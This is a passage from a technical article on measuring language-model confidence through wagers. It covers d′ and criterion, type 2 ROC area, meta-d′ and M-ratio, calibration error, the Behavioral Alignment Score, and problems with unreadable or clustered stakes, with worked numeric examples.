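| Wagering criterion, c | 0.19 | 1.07 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.82 | 1.24 |

The criterion correctly shows that the model became much more cautious. An experimenter who looked only at the hit rate would wrongly think that it had become less sure of its correct answers.

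But d′ also rises by half, even though the model ranks its answers exactly as before. d′ is calculated from normal curves, which are a poor fit for a model with only four levels of confidence. This rise could lead the experimenter to conclude that betting pounds had improved the model's insight.

The second d′ is also imprecise because only 10 errors received high stakes. Five more such errors would lower it to 1.04, and five fewer would raise it to 1.55. According to *Paradoxical Interaction between Ocular Activity, Perception, and Decision Confidence*, a reasonable estimate needs at least a moderate number of high wagers.

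### Drawing the type 2 ROC curve

A type 2 receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve avoids the assumption about normal curves. "Type 2" means the curve concerns judgements about the bettor's own answers. It plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every cut-off between high and low confidence. The area under the curve is the separation score Kumaran used, on which guessing gives 50% and ties between a correct answer and an error count as half. For these 800 answers, the area is 70% at both values of λ.

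A single bet gives only one point on the curve. Joining that point to the corners of the graph with straight lines would give an area of 66% for λ = 2.25 and 64% for λ = 3.5. Changing the possible loss gives more points.

| What the high stake adds | High stakes, λ = 2.25 | High stakes, λ = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Win 4 or lose 2 | 800 | 600 |
| Win 4 or lose 3 | 600 | 400 |
| Win 4 or lose 4 | 400 | 200 |
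| Win 4 or lose 8 | 200 | 200 |

Each column includes the points at which the model stakes high on its 200, 400 and 600 most confident answers. The point for all 800 is always a corner of the graph, so both columns give the same curve, with an area of 70%. The model's λ determines which bet produces which point but doesn't change the curve.

However, the losses have to suit the model. With λ = 1, the model would stake high on all 800 answers in the first three rows, but losses of 6, 10 and 16 points would separate its four levels of confidence.

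### Meta-d′ and its assumptions

The area under the curve also depends on the task's difficulty. A model that easily distinguishes two categories has more information about which of its answers are right. Meta-d′ is meant to correct for this. It is the first-order sensitivity, or d′ on the task itself, that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by the model's actual first-order d′ gives the M-ratio. A ratio of 1 means the ratings reflect all the information available for the task.

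Servajean and Servajean collected ratings from 1 to 5 on 10,000 or 20,000 sentences per task. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 had M-ratios from about 0.65 to 0.90. The area under the type 2 curve tended to be larger where first-order d′ was higher (rank correlation 0.9). For example, DeepSeek had a larger area but a smaller M-ratio when judging whether sentences were positive than Mistral did when distinguishing speech from writing.

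This is a good reason to prefer the M-ratio when comparing tasks. In the proposed test, the saved answers keep first-order performance constant, so the area is enough to compare payoffs.

Meta-d′ also assumes that each question has two possible answers and that the evidence follows normal distributions, usually with equal variance. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes it as strictly limited to two-alternative tasks. Servajean and Servajean say researchers can relabel the answers to open questions as correct or incorrect, but warn that this may violate the assumptions.

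Even with two alternatives, a change in loss aversion (λ) alone can change the M-ratio. If the 800 answers were unbiased responses to yes-or-no questions, first-order d′ would be 1.20. Fitting meta-d′ to the even bets alone gives about 1.3 for λ = 2.25 and 1.75 for λ = 3.5, so the M-ratio rises from 1.1 to 1.5.

*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) uses a measure based on information theory instead. Models that scored higher on this measure gained more accuracy by withholding the half of their answers with the lowest confidence.

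### Calibration error and the size of the stake

To measure calibration, the experimenter needs a wager with a range of stakes, such as the quadratic wager.

With λ = 2.25, the model in the example would stake 0.35, 0.45, 0.57 and 0.89 at its four confidence levels. With λ = 3.5, it would stake 0.26, 0.35, 0.46 and 0.84. Treating these stakes as probabilities gives an average calibration error of 16 percentage points in the first case and 25 in the second. The area under the curve is still 70% in both cases because the stakes rank the answers in the same order.

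Calibration error therefore reflects the effect of λ, but the effect looks like underconfidence. We can use the neutral ratings to distinguish the two. If the ratings stay calibrated while the stakes fall, the bet is causing the apparent underconfidence.

### Scoring confidence across risk thresholds

Calibration error doesn't distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence either. If the same model stated 99% confidence for all 800 answers, its calibration error would be 27 points, close to the 25 points for the cautious stakes. But anyone who relied on the 99% would use many wrong answers.

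*BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS), which takes that difference into account. It starts with a user who relies on an answer if and only if the model's stated confidence, s, is at least the user's required confidence, t. A correct answer earns the user 1 point, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points, and withholding an answer earns nothing.

Averaging the results over all values of t from 0 to 1 gives each answer a simple score:

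- correct answer: s
- wrong answer: s + ln(1 − s)

If a model states confidence s in an answer whose true chance of being right is p, its expected score is s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s), which is highest at s = p. BAS is therefore a proper scoring rule. At p = 0.8, a stated confidence of 80% scores 0.48 on average, 60% scores 0.42, and 99% scores only 0.07.

For the 800 answers, calibrated ratings score 0.42 and the quadratic stakes with λ = 3.5 score 0.34. A constant 99% scores −0.28, worse than withholding everything.

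Wu and colleagues used BAS to test 12 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. All scored between 0.39 and 0.76 on medical exam questions but below zero on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had nearly the same calibration error (68% and 69%) and ranked their answers about equally well. But Llama scored lower (−2.97, compared with −1.26 for Mistral) because it gave more of its wrong answers a confidence close to 100%.

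Llama's score rose to −0.25 when it was asked for three possible answers with a probability for each, and the most probable one was used. Correcting its confidence with results from other questions raised the score to 0.02. That is only slightly better than withholding every answer, since Llama was right only 19% of the time.

BAS doesn't test whether a model acts on its confidence, because the calculation applies the threshold for the model. A model can therefore score well and still bet badly. In the proposed test, the experimenter can calculate BAS separately for the neutral ratings and the quadratic stakes. If the ratings score well and the stakes don't, the model has a useful confidence signal, but something about the wager keeps the stakes from reflecting it.

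A wrong answer at 100% confidence scores minus infinity, so experimenters need to state how they handle such replies. Each of these errors loses 5.9 points if they treat 100% as 99.9%, and 8.2 points if they treat it as 99.99%.

### Replies without a readable stake

A model may write a paragraph about the bet without choosing a stake. In Karmakar and Chatterjee's audit of small open models, one wording of the questions left software able to extract a confidence figure from fewer than 5% of Mistral 7B's replies on three of the five datasets. With other wordings, the software could often extract a figure from every reply, so a single average for the model would have hidden the failure.

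Karmakar and Chatterjee left a combination of model, dataset and prompt out of their average verbal calibration results if fewer than 80% of its replies were readable. That rule prevents the worst errors but isn't strict enough for wagers. Suppose half the replies at 55% confidence in the 800-answer example contain no stake. The test would still pass, because the other 700 replies are 87.5% of the total. But leaving out the replies without stakes lowers the criterion for λ = 2.25 from 0.19 to 0.01, so the model looks bolder although none of its stakes has changed.

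Smolin and Wilder kept only cases in which all 16 of a model's replies were readable. They kept every case for GPT-5.6 Terra but only 63% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B. Experimenters should report the share of cases kept for each payoff and check whether the missing replies come from the less certain answers.

The software can also misread the original answers. Karmakar and Chatterjee asked five models to reason before choosing an option, but their scoring program mainly looked for the answer at the start of the reply. Replies that began with "The" or "Let" were usually marked wrong, and average measured accuracy fell from 80% to 14%. Searching the same replies for the final answer raised it to 76%. Saving the full text of every reply makes it possible to rescore the answers in this way.

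### Stakes bunched at a few numbers

Models that do give a number tend to reuse the same few. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that each of six models gave one of its three most common confidence ratings in 78% to 92% of replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence rating of 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. Ratings still clustered near the top when the scale ran from 60 to 100, and models still chose round numbers on unusual ranges such as 0 to 73.

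In Dai and Wang's study, every model had a higher M-ratio when it rated its confidence from 0 to 20 than from 0 to 100. But they calculated both parts of that ratio from confidence ratings, so it doesn't compare confidence with performance on the task. They also included four-option and open questions, which don't fit the assumptions behind meta-d′. The shorter scale is worth trying, but its advantage needs to be confirmed using the area under the type 2 ROC curve.

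Stakes that cluster at one value are harder to interpret than ratings that do. A model that stakes 10 out of 10 on every answer may be maximising its expected score under a linear bet, or it may tend to write 10 whatever the question. The neutral confidence rating can separate the two explanations if a model with that tendency also gives 10 as its rating on every question.

Offering the model a series of choices between a high and a low stake avoids the problem that arises when it has to write a number. Four or five loss-to-gain ratios across these choices are enough to sort its answers into several levels of confidence.
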